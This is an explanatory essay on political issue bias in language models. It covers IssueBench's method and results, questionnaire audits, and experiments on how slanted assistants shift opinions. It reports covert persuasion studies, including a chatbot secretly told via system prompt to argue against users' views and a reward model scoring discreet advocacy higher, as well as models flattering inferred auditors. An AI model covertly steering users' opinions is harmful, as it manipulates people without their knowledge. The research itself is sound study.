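# Issue bias in language models: how persistent it is, how similar across models, and why

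## What is issue bias, and why does it matter if models share it?

An issue bias is a language model's consistent tendency to take one side, or no side, when it writes about a particular public issue. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people often use them to write essays, articles, emails and song lyrics. Suppose someone asks for a blog post about AI regulation without saying which side to take, and the model argues against regulation. The user may not mind, or may not notice. But if the model does this for nearly everyone who asks, a great many people will read the same side of an unsettled public debate. If competing models lean the same way, people will get that side whichever chatbot they use.

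Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) use the AI regulation example in *IssueBench*, the largest study of issue bias so far. The example is hypothetical, and they do not report that models oppose regulation. They define an issue as any matter of public concern that people debate or decide collectively, or once did, such as the legalization of marijuana or the Yugoslav Wars. A stance is the position a text expresses on an issue, which can be for, against or neutral. Because neutral counts as a stance, a model that answers every request about abortion with a careful survey of both sides has an issue bias in this technical sense, and it may annoy a user who wanted an argument for one side.

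A model's default stance is the one it tends to take when the request doesn't specify one. A model has a distorted stance when it consistently fails to write what the user asked for. For example, it might keep producing paragraphs about the drawbacks of AI regulation when a user requests a post in favor of it.

One slanted post is not enough to show that a model has an issue bias, because models pick their words partly at random and the same request can produce different posts. If a model argued for regulation half the time and against it half the time, every post would be one-sided, but the model would have no issue bias. A user who saw only one of its posts could learn little about whether it leans. If seventy or more of a hundred posts opposed regulation, chance would be a poor explanation, since a model with no lean would produce such a result about once in 25,000 tries. The wording of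 the request could still explain the slant, since a request for an angry rap, for example, probably invites complaint. Röttger and colleagues therefore put each issue into a thousand different requests adapted from real users' prompts.

Three other things go by similar names. One is partisan bias, a pattern of issue biases that lies closer to one party's voters or positions than to another's. To detect it, researchers need outside data on what those voters or parties think, because essays alone don't show which party they are closer to. Some issue biases don't clearly favor any party. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas similar to universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to every person. A model that always argued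 for basic income would clearly have an issue bias, but it would be unclear whether that bias was partisan.

Social bias means treating groups of people differently. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* mentions racially biased predictions of who will reoffend and gender-biased hiring recommendations. A model's issue bias doesn't have to match its social bias. It could write a glowing essay on equal pay and still rank women's applications lower. Issue bias also differs from factual error. A post against AI regulation that lists real compliance costs, quotes real critics and contains no false sentence would pass a fact-check, but it can still be slanted by what it leaves out.

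Not every issue bias is a fault. Röttger and colleagues point out near-universal agreement that models should not promote racism or domestic violence, however the user phrases the request, and 25 of the 212 issues in their study concern crime or hateful ideology. A model that writes against racism every time has a very strong issue bias, and hardly anyone wants it removed. The dispute is about bias on issues that divide a society, such as AI regulation or the use of gender-inclusive language. People can also disagree about which issues count as contested. Röttger and colleagues include reducing carbon emissions because Americans disagree about it, but someone who thinks the science settles the matter may want models to take a side.

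### How developers make an assistant

Issue bias can enter a model at several stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the developer collects a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and trains a model to predict each next piece of text from what came before. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but not much use as an assistant. Given the prompt "Write a blog post about AI regulation", it may well continue with a second assignment, as if the prompt came from a teacher's list of topics. But it has learned what people tend to write about AI regulation, and if most of that text leans one way, its continuations probably will too.

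Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains it to imitate example answers. People write some of these examples, and other models write many of the rest. Text that another model wrote or graded is called synthetic data. In the next stage, preference optimization, a human or machine judge compares two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this straight from the compared pairs. Other methods use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. If the judges prefer posts that mention both sides, the assistant will learn to mention both sides of AI regulation, even though nobody wrote a rule about that topic.

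Velez and colleagues ran a small test of what a reward model's scores can favor. They had an openly available reward model score two replies to each of 437 opening messages from real conversations. None of the messages mentioned basic income. One reply slipped in a brief argument for or against it, and the other came from a model instructed to persuade openly. The discreet reply scored higher in 67% of the pairs, and in 80% of those where the open persuader did bring up basic income. An assistant trained on these scores would presumably learn to keep its advocacy short, at least with users who had asked about something else.

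The last layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running a product places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. The company can rewrite it overnight without changing the trained model. This makes it an obvious tool for deliberately slanting a chatbot, and a convenient one for researchers studying how a slanted chatbot affects people.

### How much a slanted assistant changes opinions

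Two experiments from 2026 give very different answers, and most of the interest lies in why.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published the first in *Science Advances* in March. They built a writing program with slanted autocomplete suggestions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two rounds with 2,582 participants in all. In the first round, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. One group wrote unaided. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words, generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to favor testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions.

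People who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information cannot be the whole explanation. Something about writing alongside the program mattered, though the experiment could not show what. Perhaps people adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just written, or perhaps the favored arguments simply came to mind more easily afterwards. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestion at all. (They chose not to accept, so they are not a random group, and that result deserves a little less weight.)

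The second round had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the team had recorded weeks earlier. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from the newer GPT-4. Again, those who saw slanted suggestions moved toward the model's side, and the control group did not. About three-quarters of those who had the model's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The team warned some participants in advance that the suggestions were biased and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The team measured only short-term effects, so how long the shift lasts is unknown.

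Velez and colleagues tested conditions closer to daily life. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For one group of 1,422 people, the system prompt now told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of basic income, in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups, 1,738 people in total, kept the ordinary chatbot. The researchers also assigned one of these two groups, 632 people, to have one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds. This conversation was part of the final survey after eight weeks, which 514 of the 632 took.

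The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues also translated the results into a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, where the covert campaign shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert campaign may have had no effect on the vote.

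The effect was half a point in both experiments, once from autocomplete and once from open persuasion. The questions and samples differed, so the match may be partly luck, but in both cases participants dealt with the issue directly, by writing an essay about it or discussing it. In the covert condition, the chatbot had to wait for an opening. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added platform features that steered everyone toward economic topics. When the chatbot did raise basic income, the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved the people who received them only about a fifth as much as the open conversation did.

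Someone who asks for a blog post on AI regulation has already raised the issue and gets several hundred words on it, so they are much closer to Williams-Ceci's essay writers than to people who hear about basic income while planning a budget. The closest match to issue bias may be a side experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before their main one. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, it argued only that social media is good for mental health, drawing on real research and not volunteering any of the harms. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine weeks, too small by then to distinguish from zero.

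Requests of this kind are a small part of what people do with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, showing that about 5.75% of Claude conversations in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues in the last week of September 2026. Any single issue would account for much less. The experiments also leave some gaps. In each, the researchers wrote the slant into the instructions, and a slant picked up in training could be milder. Nobody measured the effect on people who later read the finished essay or blog post. The basic income experiment pushed each person away from their own view, whereas a model with an issue bias pushes everyone in the same direction, including those who already agree.

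### Why it matters that models lean alike

Velez and colleagues think commercial pressure limits how far a company can slant its chatbot. Participants in their covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that slanted its chatbot more strongly would presumably lose more users to its competitors. This is a reasonable argument about one company acting alone, but it assumes that the competitors lean differently. If all their chatbots write against AI regulation, a user who switches in annoyance, or who asks a second chatbot for another opinion, will get much the same response.

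A lean that every model has had since release is also harder to notice, because people can't spot it by comparing a model with other models or with its own earlier answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch covert persuasion by checking when a chatbot begins to give different, more political answers to the same prompts. When the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball in May 2025, people noticed at once because no other chatbot did that and Grok had not done it before.

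Small biases have a larger total effect when models share them. Suppose that ten equally popular chatbots each move their users' opinion of AI regulation by one point. If five lean for it and five against, average opinion doesn't change. If all ten lean against it, support among their users falls by a point. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) puts the number of people who use language models each week at over a billion, so a one-point shift among all of them would be more than ten million people. Naaman told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". At one point per hundred users, that would take two million users. In a mathematical model from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), small biases in AI-edited messages also grow as they pass through a social network.

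These calculations depend on an assumed effect of one point, and the best field estimate of that effect is consistent with zero. Röttger and colleagues claim only that small but consistent biases "could plausibly have large societal impacts". That seems about right for contested issues. It does no harm for all the models to agree where nearly everyone already does, as on racism.

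## How can issue bias be measured?

The older method is to give a language model a questionnaire written for people. Researchers have often used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001 with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one running from the economic left to the right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. When David Rozado gave the quiz to 24 models for *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), they averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social one, so on average their answers were left-leaning and libertarian.

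Multiple-choice tests are inexpensive and allow direct comparison between models and people. But few people use chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions. They usually ask for a piece of writing, and a model's test answers may poorly predict what it writes.

### What happens when models answer freely

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had used the quiz on language models. In ten of them, the researchers had told the model that it must choose one of the four options. Röttger's team removed that instruction and tested ten models. Four never picked an option, another did so once, and the most compliant did so for only about three-quarters of the propositions. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. The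 quiz has no option for arguing both sides, although that is a reasonable response to a contested proposition.

Pressure got some models to choose an answer. The team added "or I will lose my job" to the instruction to choose, and then a warning that a grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still rarely chose. The Llama 2 models chose when simply told to, but stopped complying when the threats were added.

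Small changes in wording also changed the results. When the team asked GPT-3.5 for its opinion of each proposition, rather than how it perceived the proposition, its scores moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's own 2020 chart. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions.

The last experiment came closest to ordinary use. The team asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to write a blog post, an opinion piece or something similar about each proposition, and had GPT-4 label the result as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its writing. Mistral switched in the same way on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition, so at least one of the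 formats probably encourages models to agree or disagree for reasons that have little to do with politics. The prompt still limited the models by telling them to take a clear stance. Responses were also unstable within the open-ended format, where GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 propositions in one piece of writing and disagreed with them in another.

Those models are out of date, but questionnaires have similar problems with newer ones. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, sampling 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, instructions and answer format all changed the scores. The team also reconstructed the test's secret scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the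 website, which showed that 18 propositions affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one has no effect. Random answers average out at the center, so a small model that is hardly responding to the questions can look moderate.

Who is asking matters even more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide American Democrats and Republicans. When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", but rose only to 85–93% when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat. When the models were asked to describe the likely asker, 94% of their replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often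 because of the multiple-choice format. Questionnaire results may therefore partly reflect how models have learned to answer pollsters.

A questionnaire score may also not predict what a model does with a concrete proposal. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to a Swiss voter questionnaire with their votes on 48 Swiss referendums. The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire and with parties of the center on the referendums. Some of this difference arose because the questionnaire offered four answer options and the referendums only yes or no. A model's position on one did not predict its position on the other, but with only eight models the test could easily have missed a moderate link.

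Questionnaires are still useful for comparing models and finding their overall political direction. Barmettler cites work by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing under 2%, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than any single score. The overall direction also seems fairly reliable. GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, and *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) places eight models there based on the arguments they choose in open-ended answers. But a total over 62 propositions can keep its sign while a third of the individual answers reverse. The individual answers matter more for issue bias, because a user who wants an essay about the death penalty gets the model's stance on that issue rather than its average stance across issues.

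### Building a test from real requests

The *Spinning Arrow* paper recommends testing models on tasks people actually use them for, varying the wording widely, and limiting claims to the use tested. IssueBench, which has the same lead author, follows this advice for one use, help with writing.

Röttger and colleagues started with the opening messages of 1.77 million real chatbot conversations, drawn from five collections. Most came from two of these. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) holds a million conversations from about 210,000 users of a website for trying out and comparing chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their chats, and IssueBench uses an early version with 652,000 conversations. The other three are ShareGPT, whose users saved their chats with a browser plugin, and the research collections HH-Online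 and PRISM.

Simple filters removed duplicates, very short or long messages, and messages that were not in English or were about programming, leaving 408,000. GPT-4 then classified 32,100 of these as related to politics, political issues or political values. On 1,000 messages that people had already labeled, its classifications were right 94.7% of the time.

To find the issues, the team used software to sort messages with similar meanings into 396 groups of at least 15 messages each. The team discarded groups that consisted of spam, very toxic messages, predictions or formats such as grammar correction, and named one issue for each of the remaining 212. Nearly two-fifths of the political messages fitted no group, so less common topics are missing. A few issues are almost the same, such as political corruption and government corruption.

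To find the templates, the team used GPT-4 to pick out 8,700 of the political messages that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each with a blank and deleted any words that favored a side, but kept the spelling mistakes. One request for a "positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". After removing duplicates, the team had 3,916 templates. In 54% of cases, the students had to do more than replace the issue, which means many of the prompts are lightly edited versions of what people typed.

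Every issue comes in three framings. The neutral one just names the issue ("capitalism"), and the other two add a phrase of approval or disapproval ("capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"). The neutral framing measures a model's default stance, and the other two measure whether it will write what the user wants. Combining 212 issues, 3 framings and 3,916 templates gives 2.49 million prompts. To save computing time, the researchers removed near-duplicate templates and randomly sampled 1,000 of the rest, which left 636,000 prompts. They sent each prompt five times to each of eight models in November 2024, and once each to DeepSeek-v3 and Grok-3-mini in July 2025.

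### From one issue to a stance distribution

For the issue of AI regulation, the 1,000 templates produce 1,000 neutral requests, including "write me a poeem about AI regulation" and a request for "a very bad and chaotic rap" about it. A model answers them all, and another language model, the judge, assigns each answer one of six labels. "Only pro" means that the text presents only the favorable side. "Mostly pro" means that about 90% of it is favorable, with a small mention of the other side. "Neutral" covers both plain description and a rough balance of arguments. "Mostly con" and "only con" mirror the two favorable labels, and the sixth label is for refusals. A text that is 70% favorable falls between the definitions of "mostly pro" and "neutral", but the judge still has to choose one.

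The shares of the six labels make up the model's stance distribution on that issue. The middle column below shows an invented distribution for AI regulation. The right-hand column shows real results for how Grok 4.3 wrote about introducing a third legal gender. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports these results, using a Swedish version of IssueBench with 107 issues and 77 translated templates.

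| Label | AI regulation (invented, 1,000 answers) | Third legal gender, Grok 4.3 (real, 77 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Only pro | 30 | 11 |
| Mostly pro | 80 | 1 |
| Neutral | 270 | 25 |
| Mostly con | 450 | 17 |
| Only con | 160 | 20 |
| Refusal | 10 | 3 |

Röttger and colleagues say that a model has a clear tendency on an issue when a single label covers at least half of its answers. This rule is fairly strict. Under it, the invented model has no clear tendency even though 61% of its texts oppose regulation, because those texts are split between two labels. They also repeated their analysis with the "only" and "mostly" labels merged, and the invented model would then count as opposed.

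Bruinsma and colleagues also compute an average for each distribution, scoring "only pro" as +2, "mostly pro" as +1, "neutral" as 0 and the two con labels as −1 and −2, and leaving out refusals. For Grok this gives (2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20) / 74 = −0.46, a mild lean against. The average makes comparisons easier but hides how the texts are distributed. Grok wrote 11 wholly favorable texts and 20 wholly hostile ones, but a model whose 74 texts were all either neutral or mildly critical could have reached the same score.

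### How good is the judge?

The judge labels every answer, so the results depend on its accuracy. To choose a judge, two of the researchers labeled 500 answers from a pilot study by hand and disagreed on only 14. They then tried 13 language models as judges, with eight versions of the instructions. The best was Llama-3.1-70B, which is also one of the ten models being tested for issue bias.

The judge had a macro F1 of 0.77 on the pilot texts. For each label, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the judge's uses of the label that are correct and recall (R) is the share of the texts deserving the label that get it. Macro F1 is the plain average over the six labels. For "mostly pro", the judge had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.78, for an F1 of 0.60, so about half the pilot texts it called "mostly pro" belonged under another label, usually "only pro". After collecting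 all the answers, the lead author labeled another 900, spread evenly over the ten models and three framings, and the judge's macro F1 on these was about 0.78.

| Label | F1, 500 pilot answers | F1, 900 later answers | Human count (of 900) | Judge's count (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only pro | 0.84 | 0.80 | 203 | 166 |
| Mostly pro | 0.60 | 0.70 | 167 | 207 |
| Neutral | 0.68 | 0.77 | 157 | 156 |
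| Mostly con | 0.64 | 0.74 | 170 | 155 |
| Only con | 0.87 | 0.83 | 172 | 181 |
| Refusal | 0.98 | 0.91 | 31 | 35 |

Most of the judge's errors confuse "only" with "mostly", and merging those labels raises the pilot score to 0.88. Across the two sets, people labeled 1,059 answers pro or con, and the judge put only 8 of them on the opposite side. Its labels are therefore reliable evidence of which side a model takes. They are less reliable for measuring how often models hedge, because the judge found about a quarter more "mostly pro" texts among the 900 than the human did.

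The neutral label is harder to assess. In the pilot set, the judge labeled only 58% of the neutral texts as neutral and the rest as leaning. In the later answers, it labeled 77% of the neutral ones correctly, and its errors in the two directions canceled out almost exactly, so the total was nearly right.

Llama-3.1-70B labels every model's answers, including its own, so any slant it has could affect the results. If it tended to label balanced answers as favorable, models would look more positive than they are. The hand-labeled answers show no such general slant, since it labeled 39 neutral answers as pro and 34 as con. It could still err toward pro on some issues and toward con on others, but the 1,400 hand-labeled answers include fewer than seven per issue, too few to check this. Such errors would affect all ten models' answers to the same issue, which matters when comparing the models.

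The instructions, at least as printed, also contain an error. Their example of a "mostly con" text ends by calling it a core example of label 2, which is "mostly pro". The error seems to have had little effect, since the judge put only 3 of 226 such texts on the pro side. Röttger and colleagues tried several newer models as judges after the main analysis, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a macro F1 of 0.82. They expect better judges to reduce the noise in later studies. Bruinsma and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash for the Swedish texts, but have not finished checking its labels against human readers' labels.

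### What IssueBench leaves out

A thousand templates are more than enough. Röttger and colleagues redid their analysis with smaller random sets and found that 250 templates gave nearly the same stance distributions. The difference was smaller than that between two sizes of the same company's model. One answer per prompt also did about as well as five, so future studies can use a twentieth as many answers. A share near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 answers, 3.2 with 250 and 5.7 with the 77 of the Swedish study, so a small set can easily put an issue near 50% on the wrong side of it. Adding templates from the same pool reduces this error but doesn't make the pool more representative.

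The "neutral" framing can still favor one side. Many human writers asked for an essay about helping the homeless or reducing carbon emissions would take it as an invitation to argue in favor, because the phrase already names a goal. The Swedish prompts are more one-sided. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. None of the six models they tested wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals in this framing, and Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the wording may be part of the reason.

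IssueBench is only in English, but Röttger and colleagues say anyone can translate the templates or add local issues, as the Swedish study has since done. The effect of language seems to depend on the model. In Barmettler's referendum experiment, GPT-5.4 gave consistent votes across four languages 98% of the time and Mistral's model only 50%. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models stayed on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, although their exact scores shifted. The general direction of a model's bias probably carries over to other languages better than the details do.

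Each test also consists of a single request, with no information about the user. Real users reply, object and ask for changes, and some chatbots have a good deal of information about them. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a test of 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese, found that they mirrored the user's opinion two to three times as often in a debate as under direct questioning. That study tested opinions rather than essays, but together with Törnberg and Schimmel's results it suggests that default stances could weaken or reverse once a user's politics become apparent. Writing is also only one use of a chatbot, and Röttger and colleagues say in an earlier version of their paper that the same method would work for questions from people looking for information.

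The issues come mostly from messages people typed in 2023 and 2024, on research websites or with a plugin installed. Controversies that arose later are missing unless people were already asking about them. Each issue counts once, whether it came from 15 messages or 540, so a model that is biased on half the issues isn't necessarily biased on half of people's requests. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the set doesn't represent any particular country or culture, and suggest that others build versions that do.

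The most serious gap in IssueBench is the lack of human writing to compare with the models' writing. If a thousand people wrote a blog post, essay or rap about gender-inclusive language, perhaps most of them would favor it too, since people who choose to write about a subject often care about it. IssueBench can show that a model leans, but not whether it leans more than the people it is writing for. It does compare the models with American voters on 20 issues, but those voters answered yes or no in an online poll rather than writing about the issues.

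Another design avoids this problem by starting from human text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* asked models to improve posts that people had written while preserving their meaning, then measured how far the stance moved. Google's Gemma 3 12B made the posts more favorable on every topic tested except atheism, where it made them less favorable. Across models and topics, the shift correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinion the model expressed when asked to write its own statement.

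## How common are consistent stances, and whose opinions do they match?

Röttger and colleagues sent IssueBench's requests to ten models from six developers. In November 2024 they tested two sizes of Meta's Llama-3.1, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, two sizes of OLMo-2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They added DeepSeek-v3 and xAI's Grok-3-mini in July 2025. The "8B" in a name such as Llama-3.1-8B means that the model has 8 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. All ten models are now old, several were small or cheap even when new, and none is a Claude or Gemini model. Other researchers tested newer models in 2025 and 2026.

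When the request only named the issue, every model had a clear default stance on at least 156 of the 212 issues, or 74%. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180, or 85%. The table shows how many issues had a single label covering at least half of a model's texts. "Favorable" combines the issues where that label was "only pro" or "mostly pro", and "opposed" combines those where it was one of the two con labels.

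| Model | Favorable | Neutral | Opposed | Any clear stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 55 | 43 | 156 (including one issue it mostly refused) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 | 62 | 40 | 160 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58 | 68 | 33 | 159 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 60 | 71 | 31 | 162 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 62 | 76 | 33 | 171 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 66 | 65 | 39 | 170 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 67 | 65 | 39 | 171 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 50 | 63 | 46 | 159 |
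| Grok-3-mini | 59 | 78 | 37 | 174 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 69 | 44 | 180 |

The last column overstates how opinionated the models are because it counts neutral as a stance. Excluding neutral issues and the one refusal, each model took a side on between 91 and 111 issues, or 43–52% of the total. GPT-4o-mini is at the top of that range, favoring 67 issues and opposing 44.

### How much depends on the 50% rule

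If a model's texts were spread randomly across the six labels, each label would cover about 17% of them, so 50% is well above chance. Röttger and colleagues also found that on many issues the most common label covered far more than half of the texts. They write that it "very rarely" covered less than half, which seems inconsistent with their own counts of 32 such issues for GPT-4o-mini and 56 for the smaller Llama.

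When Röttger and colleagues merged the "only" and "mostly" labels, the models looked even more consistent. Merging can only add issues to the one-sided total, so 91 to 111 is a minimum, apart from errors by the judge model. But the rule can also be lenient. It would count a model as favorable even if half its texts were neutral and the other half "mostly pro".

All ten models usually added a caveat when they wrote in favor of something and usually left it out when they wrote against. GPT-4o-mini's typical text was "mostly pro" on 55 of the 67 issues it favored, but "only con" on 24 of the 44 it opposed. Some of this difference arises because the judge uses the "mostly pro" label too often. More of it is probably due to the choice of issues. A caveat would be odd on the 25 issues about crime or hateful ideology, and each model wrote "only con" texts on about that many issues (22 to 27).

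### Which issues get a side

Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrote most consistently against domestic violence, the Holocaust, racial discrimination, sexual coercion and racism, all issues on which there is broad consensus. Since the ten models behave so similarly, these results are a fair guide to the others.

GPT-4o-mini was almost always neutral on some contested issues, most consistently on the ethics of abortion, the ethics of genetic engineering, the impact of social media on society, the societal impact of AI, and "US Democrats and Republicans". Röttger and colleagues expected a model to be neutral on issues that divide society.

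It took a side on other contested issues, and wrote most consistently in favor of gender diversity, helping the homeless, environmental sustainability, reducing carbon emissions and gender-inclusive language. Americans are divided on gender-inclusive language and carbon emissions, according to surveys that Röttger and colleagues cite. Helping the homeless is a less clear example of a contested issue, because hardly anyone opposes the goal and the political disagreement is mostly about who should pay and what kind of help works.

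Nobody has rated all 212 issues for how contested they are, so we don't know exactly how many contested issues get a side. We can set a rough lower bound for the 187 issues that aren't about crime or hateful ideology. Even if GPT-4o-mini took a side on all 25 of the crime and hateful ideology issues, it also took a side on at least 86 of the other 187, or 46%. Röttger and colleagues describe the vast majority of the 187 as much more contested than those 25, though a few clearly aren't, such as political corruption, which has no open supporters.

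### Why abortion gets balance and gender-inclusive language doesn't

Röttger and colleagues did not test why models treat some issues neutrally and take a side on others, so any explanation is conjecture for now.

The wording of the issues may partly explain why models treat some neutrally and others favorably. Four of the five most neutrally treated issues are about the "ethics" or "impact" of something, which largely requires the writer to weigh arguments. The five most favorably treated issues name a goal or a practice, which already invites a favorable text. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because IssueBench also phrases the death penalty as a matter of ethics, and the models clearly oppose it. A researcher could test the effect of wording by requesting texts about "the legalization of abortion" and "the ethics of gender-inclusive language" and checking whether models treat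 the first issue more favorably and the second more neutrally than before.

Another possibility is that the models learned to treat abortion as a controversy and gender-inclusive language as a matter of courtesy. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists default behaviors the company wanted from its models in 2024, including "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate". On abortion, a model following the first two would give a balanced answer, and each side would say that kindness supports its own position. On gender-inclusive language, someone grading a model's answers could easily see the favorable text as the kind one. Röttger and colleagues similarly suggest that models may support same-sex marriage because of training in fairness and kindness rather than because Democrats support it.

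There is little direct evidence for this. In its *Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said that it had not yet used the rules in their current form, though parts came from guidance it had already used in training. That was in May 2024, about two months before the date on the GPT-4o-mini version that Röttger and colleagues list. The rules were also only OpenAI's, while models from other developers have much the same biases. And kindness has little to do with carbon emissions. A model might favor cutting them because it treats the question as one of scientific fact, on which an "objective" text would take a side. In a comment on the objectivity rule, reprinted in Virtualization Review (2024), OpenAI predicted that "different parties will have different opinions on what is objective and true". The company has since changed the rules substantially, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, so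 the 2024 wording can help explain only models from that period.

The training text might also differ between the issues. Both sides of the abortion debate have published arguments for decades, whereas guides to gender-inclusive writing presumably come mostly from people who favor it. This is a guess, and someone would have to count documents on the web to confirm it.

### Comparing the models with American voters

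To find out whether these stances match those of one party's voters, Röttger and colleagues used iSideWith, a website where people answer yes-or-no questions about political issues. Twenty of its questions matched issues in IssueBench. For each one, they compared the answers of self-identified Democrats and Republicans in the United States with the neutral-framing texts of the largest model from each family.

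The comparison uses the same scale, from −1 to 1, for voters and models. A voter group's score is the share who say yes minus the share who say no, so a 70 to 30 split in favor gives +0.40. A model's score is the share of its texts labeled "only pro" or "mostly pro" minus the share labeled "mostly con" or "only con". The distance between a model and a voter group is the absolute difference between their scores, averaged over the 20 issues.

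| Model | Distance to Democrats | Distance to all US voters | Distance to Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

On average, the models were 0.27 away from Democrats and 0.77 away from Republicans. A group's score moves by 0.02 when one voter in a hundred switches from yes to no, so about 14 in every hundred Democrats would have to change their answer on a typical issue to match the models, compared with about 39 in every hundred Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. They were 0.33 to 0.42 away from the electorate as a whole, which is farther than they were from Democrats but about half their distance from Republicans.

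Neutral texts complicate the comparison because they add nothing to a model's score, while iSideWith's headline results count every voter as a yes or a no. A model that wrote only neutral texts would score 0 on every issue, so it would appear closer to Democrats if they were more evenly split than Republicans on these 20 issues. Röttger and colleagues don't report how far such a model would be from each party, which would be a useful baseline. But neutral texts can't explain the whole result, because they don't make scores more extreme, and on eight of the issues the models' scores were more extreme than either party's, mostly in the progressive direction.

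### The death penalty as an example

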